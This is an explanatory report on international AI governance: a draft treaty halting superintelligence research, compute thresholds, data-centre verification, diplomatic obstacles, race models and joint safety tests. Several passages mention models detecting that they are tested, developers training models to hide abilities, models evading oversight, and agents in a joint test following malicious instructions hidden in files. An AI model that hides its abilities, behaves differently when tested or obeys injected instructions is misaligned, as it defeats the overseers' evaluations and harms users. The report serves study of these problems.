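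Limits on training would not work without control of the hardware. Clusters would have to be in declared, monitored facilities if they had more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them if necessary and submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would still count until inspectors had watched it being destroyed. Private owners could keep their data centres, and people could keep using existing AI services.

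New chips would be monitored from the factory onwards. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, which would give them a reason to join. The council could also cap yearly chip production so that no country could stockpile chips and then withdraw from the treaty.

The most unusual part is a ban on research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification. The institute estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so governments could check compliance by interviewing them, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scientists could still develop narrow systems, such as self-driving cars. The boundary would be hard to draw, because the same idea can improve both a medical program and a general model.

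Enforcement would start with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, states could disrupt a project by "other means at their disposal", which could include sabotage or a military strike. A state that misread the evidence could therefore start a war over an ordinary data centre. The draft includes a procedure for settling disputes first, but its inspectors would need to work quickly to help in a crisis.

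Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will for such a treaty. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. Those first stages would overlap with the incident reports and shared tests that many governments already say they want.

### Chips, time and operations

Inspectors can estimate the largest training run a data centre could have completed from one equation:

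operations = chips × speed × utilisation × time

Speed is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, about 10¹⁵ for an H100. Utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, 16 chips perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4×10¹⁵ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 156 million seconds, or five years. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

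| Chips | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

The result depends on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format, which roughly doubles the chip's speed. Under these assumptions, the 16 chips reach 10²⁴ operations in two years. Scher and colleagues reasonably call this "somewhat impractical" for someone trying to cheat, but two years is short compared with a halt that might last for decades.

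### Why a fixed threshold weakens

The equation counts operations, not how efficiently a developer uses them. On past trends, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After t years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would therefore achieve as much as a run of 3ᵗ × 10²⁴ operations did at the start. That is nine times as many operations after two years and about 80 times as many after four.

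To hold ability constant, negotiators would have to divide the limit by three every year, to about 10²³ after two years. The permitted size of an unmonitored cluster would have to shrink at the same rate. A limit of sixteen chips would fall to five after one year and to less than one after three, when the treaty would begin to cover computers in ordinary offices and homes. The institute wants to restrict research mainly for this reason.

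Progress also includes sudden jumps that the average does not show. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to almost two years of normal progress. Inspectors might have little warning of another such invention.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, disclosed this on 4 December 2026. He said that a threshold of 10²⁶, which Anthropic had accepted as a starting point when it supported a Californian safety law, could miss capable models. The company now recommends 10²⁵, but if efficiency keeps tripling every year, this tenfold cut would make up for only about two years of progress.

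In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. A reply pointed out that the word "most" means Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. The disclosure is still a problem for any treaty that sets a high limit and never revises it. It is less of a problem for a limit of 10²⁴, which is a hundred times lower, but such a limit would also stop far more of the industry's work.

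Lowering the number also would not restrict models that developers have already trained. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that once an AI can do much of the work of improving AI, a treaty must control how people run it as well as how they train new models. OpenAI has since reported early evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. A treaty drafted today might therefore need more intrusive checks than the institute proposed.

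### Checking a data centre

Suppose a company in a country that has joined such a treaty has 10,000 H100 chips in one building. The country's government first declares the site. Other governments can compare the declaration with satellite images and electricity records, since the building would draw roughly 14 megawatts. According to Scher and colleagues, a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and think finding fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

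Inspectors then count the chips and match their serial numbers with the register and the maker's sales records. New chips are easier to check than old ones because few companies are involved in making them. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, produces about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. China is building its own supply chain, so its factories would need inspectors too. For chips sold before the treaty, inspectors would depend on incomplete records and what owners told them.

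Inspectors cannot tell from a correct count how the chips have been used. In the 90 days between two updates of the register, 10,000 chips could train a model with about 3×10²⁵ operations, thirty times the limit, or they could answer customers' questions, which is legal. Sensors for power, heat and network traffic can help inspectors tell the two apart, because with the methods of 2025, chips exchange much more data when training a model than when running a finished one. Inspectors could also require slow cables that make large training runs impractical. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving customers, because a model in that stage of training also spends much of its time producing answers.

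A company could keep a record of every computing job it runs, and inspectors could rerun a random sample on chips they trust. If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance of catching at least one false record in a sample of n is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 5% of the records false, a sample of 60 gives about a 95% chance. The method needs complete records and a way to allow for the tiny numerical differences between chips. It can't detect jobs run on chips that the company never declared.

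Inspectors would also be on site. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world. The draft also allows short-notice visits to undeclared sites, as the chemical weapons treaty does.

Compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, so testers would then examine the models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute already does this for frontier models, with developers' consent. A treaty could make access compulsory, but the tests would still be unreliable, because some models can detect when they are being tested and a developer might train a model to hide its abilities. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors give a model extra training to bring out hidden abilities.

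All these checks expose secrets. A model's weights can be worth billions of dollars, and the draft would let Chinese inspectors examine an American company's training code. The draft requires supervised access and a log of who saw what, and it bars inspectors from taking data away. Sensitive sites could rely more on automatic monitoring and admit fewer foreigners. American officials who already accuse China of stealing AI on an industrial scale would probably want much stronger protection.

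| Task | Methods that exist | Methods still in research |
|---|---|---|
| Find sites | Satellite images, power records, intelligence | Reliable detection of small clusters |
| Count chips | Serial numbers, sales records, seals | Secure proof of a chip's location |
| Check their use | Cameras, power and network sensors, operators' records | Monitoring built into chips that a state cannot defeat; large-scale reruns |
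| Test models | Tests for known dangerous abilities | Tests that a model cannot recognise or deliberately fail |
| Protect secrets | Supervised access and logs | Proofs that a run obeyed the rules without revealing the code |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of checks. One relies on security features inside chips, two on separate devices attached to the chips, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to get past all six. But the technical layers need years of work. A 2024 estimate put secure monitoring inside chips two to five years away, and more than a year later Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress, so they chose physical inspection. Governments could start that sooner, but it requires much more trust between them.

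### Objections and replies

Hidden facilities are the most serious technical problem. Supporters answer that a secret project has to hide its purchases, electricity use and staff all at once, and that one whistleblower can expose it. This argument is convincing for the enormous data centres behind frontier models but much weaker near the draft's limits. A cluster of 100 chips, about the size at which detection becomes difficult, could reach 10²⁴ operations in less than ten months. Such a violation would not produce a frontier model by itself, so the danger depends on how much more efficient training becomes. A higher threshold would be easier to verify but would allow more dangerous models.

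AI chips also run weather forecasts, drug research and millions of everyday conversations. The institute replies that inspectors would restrict what the chips do, but people could still own them. This reply works best for finished models, which would keep running, and less well for new science, because a researcher with a large medical model would need an exception from a body that either the United States or China could overrule.

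A long halt would also mean giving up treatments, scientific discoveries and economic growth. OpenAI wants limits, but for such reasons it considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Scher and colleagues accept the loss because extinction would be irreversible. Their argument is strong for anyone who believes the danger is near 10% and that a halt would remove most of it. A government that thinks the danger is a thousand times smaller, or that a halt would fail, has little reason to accept that loss. OpenAI's approach would sacrifice less at first, because developers could continue after each successful safety check, but its effects depend on how demanding the checks are.

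Critics also fear that a treaty would concentrate power, since governments would track chips and question scientists. The institute replies that without a treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. It adds that narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries could limit abuse. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close. But the proposed council would have only two members at first, and most of the world would have no vote on rules it had to obey.

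The council's voting rule would also weaken inspections. The council must approve each short-notice visit by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a visit to its own territory. Under the chemical weapons treaty, such a visit goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Both countries would probably demand a veto before joining, and each would then have to rely on its own intelligence services to detect violations by the other.

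## Why states find it hard to hold one dialogue

Governments have to agree on which AI risk they are limiting before inspectors can check the limit, and so far they discuss the risks separately. The table shows which risks the main texts and processes address. "Covered" means that a text contains a duty, request or task on the subject, "mentioned" means that it only names the subject, and "excluded" means that governments ruled the subject out. A dash means that the text has no provision on the subject.

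| Instrument or proposal | Misuse | Loss of control | Military use | Harm to rights | Economic disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Mentioned | — | Excluded | Covered | — |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Covered | Covered | Excluded | Covered | Covered |
| Call for Control and Paris Declaration, taken together | Covered | Covered | — | — | — |
| Singapore's idea of a UN convention | Covered | Covered | Mentioned | — | Covered |
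| China's cooperation organization (WAICO) | — | — | — | — | Covered, as unequal access |
| Draft text on autonomous weapons | — | Covered, for weapons | Covered | — | — |

The American and Chinese incident channel is missing because neither government has said what counts as an incident. Singapore's row comes from a speech by Vivian Balakrishnan. Garekar reports that he also asked his audience whether they wanted the nuclear button "in the hands of a human being or an AI".

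No row in the table covers all five groups of risk. The only treaty listed has no rule on loss of control. Governments made their most detailed requests on that subject in declarations that neither the United States nor China signed. The UN bodies have the widest scope but cannot make rules. Governments have been willing to discuss a broad agenda or to accept legal duties, but have not yet done both in the same forum.

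The most awkward gap is in the coverage of military risks. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that advances in civilian AI affect international security in several ways. People can misuse them for cyberattacks and weapons development, and companies that release very capable open models could change how countries compete in military technology. The civilian forums may not discuss this effect on military competition, and the weapons talks deal only with weapons. SIPRI also notes that since 2023 the wider debate has included software that helps officers choose targets and plan operations. The draft on autonomous weapons does not regulate this software.

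Governments have admitted for some time that the dangers exist, but have found it harder to decide what to deal with first. In Seoul in May 2024, more than two dozen countries, including the United States, named two possible "severe risks": help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight (The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024)).

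### Which risks come first

China's regulators put political risks first. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines standards that the country's internet regulator released in March 2025. Developers must guard against 31 risks, and the first group is violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 helped write the standards.

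The article disputes some Western researchers' view that Chinese and international thinking on AI safety is converging. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had seen a "strong similarity" in the pledge's approach to catastrophic risks. Both can be right, because a company can test a model for both forbidden opinions and help with biological weapons. But the order of priorities would matter in a treaty. If states accepted a general duty to test for "safety", China could count its 2,000 questions as compliance.

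The two governments have also wanted to discuss different things. At their talks in Geneva in May 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift export controls. The problem persisted in September 2026. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, criticises Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat, and Beijing for not publishing an agenda or specific aims for the renewed talks. Many African and Asian governments instead prioritise getting access to the technology at all.

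### Words that do not match

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In English, safety usually concerns faults and accidents, and security concerns attackers. The Chinese companies' 2024 pledge uses *anquan* in its Chinese title and "safety and security" in its English text. A Chinese official who agrees to discuss *anquan* may have hackers or social stability in mind, while an American counterpart is thinking of a model that deceives its developer.

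Experts from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University have worked on this problem in an unofficial dialogue since 2019. They noticed early on that without shared definitions they could not be sure of each other's views, according to a participant quoted by Brookings (2025). Each side therefore wrote its own glossary. The American one, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), defines loss of control as a context in which people are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system". Its definition of existential risk includes any event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, whereas many researchers use the term only for human extinction or something equally final. A diplomat could therefore dismiss a clause on existential risk as science fiction when its drafters meant it to cover a terrible pandemic.

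The glossary work is slow. The American team published its first list in August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. At talks in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risks and each defined nine of them (Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025)). Parallel glossaries help each team see where the other differs, but a treaty needs one definition of each term that both sides accept.

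### Many forums with different members

A government that wanted to follow AI diplomacy in the autumn of 2026 needed people in New York in September, online in October, in Paris and Geneva in November, and then back in New York for the divided committee vote. Only some of these meetings were open to every state. The United States and China also held two bilateral meetings.

The Center on International Cooperation describes AI governance as moving at three scales: coalitions of like-minded states, the narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's universal processes, where the other efforts might eventually meet. Small groups can act while large ones are stuck, but each group writes its own definitions and forms, and membership can become a sign of loyalty. Xiao reports that some people in Washington saw WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on the supply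 chains for chips and AI. The network of government testing institutes has the same weakness. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) listed ten founding members, including the United States and Kenya but not China.

### Unequal expertise and travel budgets

Large foreign ministries can staff all these meetings. Smaller ones have to choose among them, and the weapons talks alone took 30 days in Geneva over three years. EconoTimes reports that Zambia abstained in the November vote because it lacked the money to take part.

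Paying for delegates' flights would not solve the whole problem, because a delegate also needs someone at home who can test a model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve African projects that evaluated AI between 2022 and 2025. It found none that combined its own computing power with a permanent team and a mandate of several years. Kenya's AI safety institute has the last two but, on the public record, no dedicated computers. The paper also cites a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing resources. A government that cannot test models itself has to rely on tests by foreign institutes or by the companies whose products it wants to judge.

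### Knowledge held by companies

Rich governments depend on the companies too. Companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier risks, while governments hold the power to make policy and manage a crisis. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap". This is why the Security Council invited three chief executives to brief it in September 2026. The gap also weakens diplomats' position, since a delegate who needs OpenAI to explain a risk cannot easily tell when the explanation favours OpenAI.

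Companies can also make agreements with each other. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Such tests might have improved safety sooner than any treaty could, but governments would have had no treaty right to see the results.

### Years of talks, months between models

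OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. During those months the Council of Europe's convention, which had opened for signature a year earlier, gained no ratifications. The United States and China held no official talks on AI for two years after Geneva, a gap Xiao calls remarkable given the pace of the technology.

The convention took five years from mandate to signature. Even at the slower of the two rates that the UN's Scientific Panel cites, the length of the software tasks AI can complete would double eight times in that period, making them about 250 times as long. The drafters kept the text from becoming obsolete by leaving out technical thresholds, so it does little about frontier models. States can move faster after a shock, as they did after Chernobyl.

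### The incentive to race

Governments that agreed on priorities and definitions might still prefer to race to develop AI. A simple model with two states helps explain why. Each state either restrains its development or races, and the table gives its payoff. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for the United States or China.

| A state's choice | The other state restrains | The other state races |
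|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 in the first case, 2 in the second | 1 |

The first case is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other state restrains itself, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining itself. If the other races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if they had restrained themselves.

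In the second case, racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner might lose control of what it has built. The best choice then depends on how much a state trusts the other to show restraint. If it puts the probability of that at p, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing when p is 50% or more.

Inspections can change the first case. Suppose inspectors have a probability q of catching a state that races alone, and a state they catch suffers a penalty c. Racing alone is then worth 4 − qc, so neither state gains by abandoning mutual restraint when qc is at least 1. If q is 25%, the penalty must be at least 4, which is the full value of racing alone without inspections.

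That condition keeps an agreement stable once both states trust it. For a state with doubts, restraint is the best choice only when p × q × c is at least 1. If q × c equals 2, for example, the first case turns into the second, and 50% confidence in the other side is enough. Both states racing also remains a stable outcome, so inspections alone do not get an agreement started.

Researchers disagree over which case fits AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) supports the first. It defines a state's security as the state's own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's capability weighted by how hostile the two states are. By this formula, a state that slows down alone becomes less secure. But the formula leaves out catastrophe, so caution can never make a state more secure in it, however great the danger.

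*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of disaster for both sides, and that the harm from disaster can outweigh the value of winning. If leaders think the harm would be low and the two states are nearly level, both race. With greater harm, the game becomes one of trust, in which each state will pause if it expects the other to. With very great harm, each state pauses whatever the other does. A cautious state that is ahead may also pause while the other races to overtake it.

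The conclusion that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest is sound within the model, but much depends on what leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is rising, relying largely on open letters and opinion polls, such as a 2023 survey in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Such polls are weak evidence of what President Trump believes, and he has called the existential threat a hoax. Co-author Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

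Other researchers question how much winning the race is worth. Leonard Dung, another co-author, argued in earlier work with Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage, which would reduce the 4 in the table. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the related point that inspections reduce the reward for cheating as well as raising the chance of detection, because they make it harder for a cheat to build a large lead. But openness can also do harm, as an early race model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues found that teams may cut corners on safety if they know too much about a rival's progress.

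*To regulate or not* (2019) already includes a probability of detection. In its model, many teams compete over repeated rounds, and a team that others find to be unsafe earns nothing from its products in that round. This penalty resembles a market ban more than a fine between states, and may be easier to impose on a company.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a secret project could catch up. A follower that broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to draw level with the halted leader, but after two years it would need only 5.7. As the time to respond shrinks, each state needs more monitoring, and in Gan's example the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving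 the cost of monitoring extends that limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

Gan takes many of his inputs from a fictional scenario, so his figure of month 18.9 is not a sound basis for planning. The mechanism is still plausible, and it is a good reason for a treaty to limit the growth of computing power as well as training. All these models simplify heavily. Most treat a government as a single player, but a company may race even if its government would rather wait.

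### Talks between scientists

Chinese and Western scientists kept meeting while their governments did not. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have taken place five times, from Oxford in October 2023 to London in April 2026 (Tsinghua IIIS, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026).

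The London participants warned that within a year groups with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states. They asked governments and developers to set ability thresholds that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write them into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" (full text in Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). Their statement is far more specific than anything Washington and Beijing have agreed on, since it is easier for people to be specific when they speak only for themselves.

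The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The dialogue was five years old when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but it is hard to tell whether its experts influenced them. There is better evidence of an effect inside China. In tracing the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the Western testing institutes, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that senior Chinese figures helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern at home by attending the Bletchley summit and signing a statement on extinction risk.

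Xiao writes that American and Chinese researchers now have fewer chances to meet, and wants assurances that attending meetings will not cause them trouble with later travel. Written work can fill some of the gap. In July 2026, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* set out a shared agenda that includes secure testing facilities and ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

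### Joint tests

The network of testing institutes has published three joint exercises. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that in a 2024 pilot, members ran a model on two software platforms and compared how their methods affected the results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second exercise, which tested whether a model's safeguards hold in different languages.

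*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested AI agents. Working in nine languages, two models attempted tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. A model passed if, for example, it refused a criminal request or ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file. The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. Under a treaty that required a 50% pass rate, the larger model would therefore have qualified in some languages and failed in others.

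The testers cared more about method than about scores, and they found many problems. They ran only 156 tasks for each model and language, once each. Some agents detected that they were in a simulation. Human reviewers disagreed, for instance on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Two other AI models served as judges, and their verdicts differed from the human reviewers' on 15% to 41% of the tasks, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Officials need to know about these problems before they write a test into law, and identifying them jointly is probably the exercise's main achievement.

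Participation was uneven. The United States helped to lead the pilot but is not listed as a participant in the two later exercises, and China took part in none of the three. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. There is no record of Canada, a rich country, running a model either, so a country's wealth does not fully explain who ran them. Kenya and Canada may also have chosen their roles. Adan and colleagues want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work.

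### Money for developing countries

Governments have tried funding less than any other remedy. The UN's proposed global fund and the African fund announced in Kigali have no results yet.

On a smaller scale, some AI developers give researchers free credits to use their models, and cloud companies run academic programmes in Africa. The twelve projects that Adan and colleagues studied suggest that the terms of such help matter as much as the amount. Teams that designed their own tests but ran them on resources controlled by others had at most partial independence, because a provider could end their access. Only two projects, Sunbird and SAfriSenti, were highly independent, and both controlled their own resources while their funding lasted. Twelve cases are too few to prove a rule, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of independence partly determines the result. Still,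 a donor who wants Zambia or Kenya to check a company's claims would do better to pay for computers and permanent staff than to give out credits from that company.
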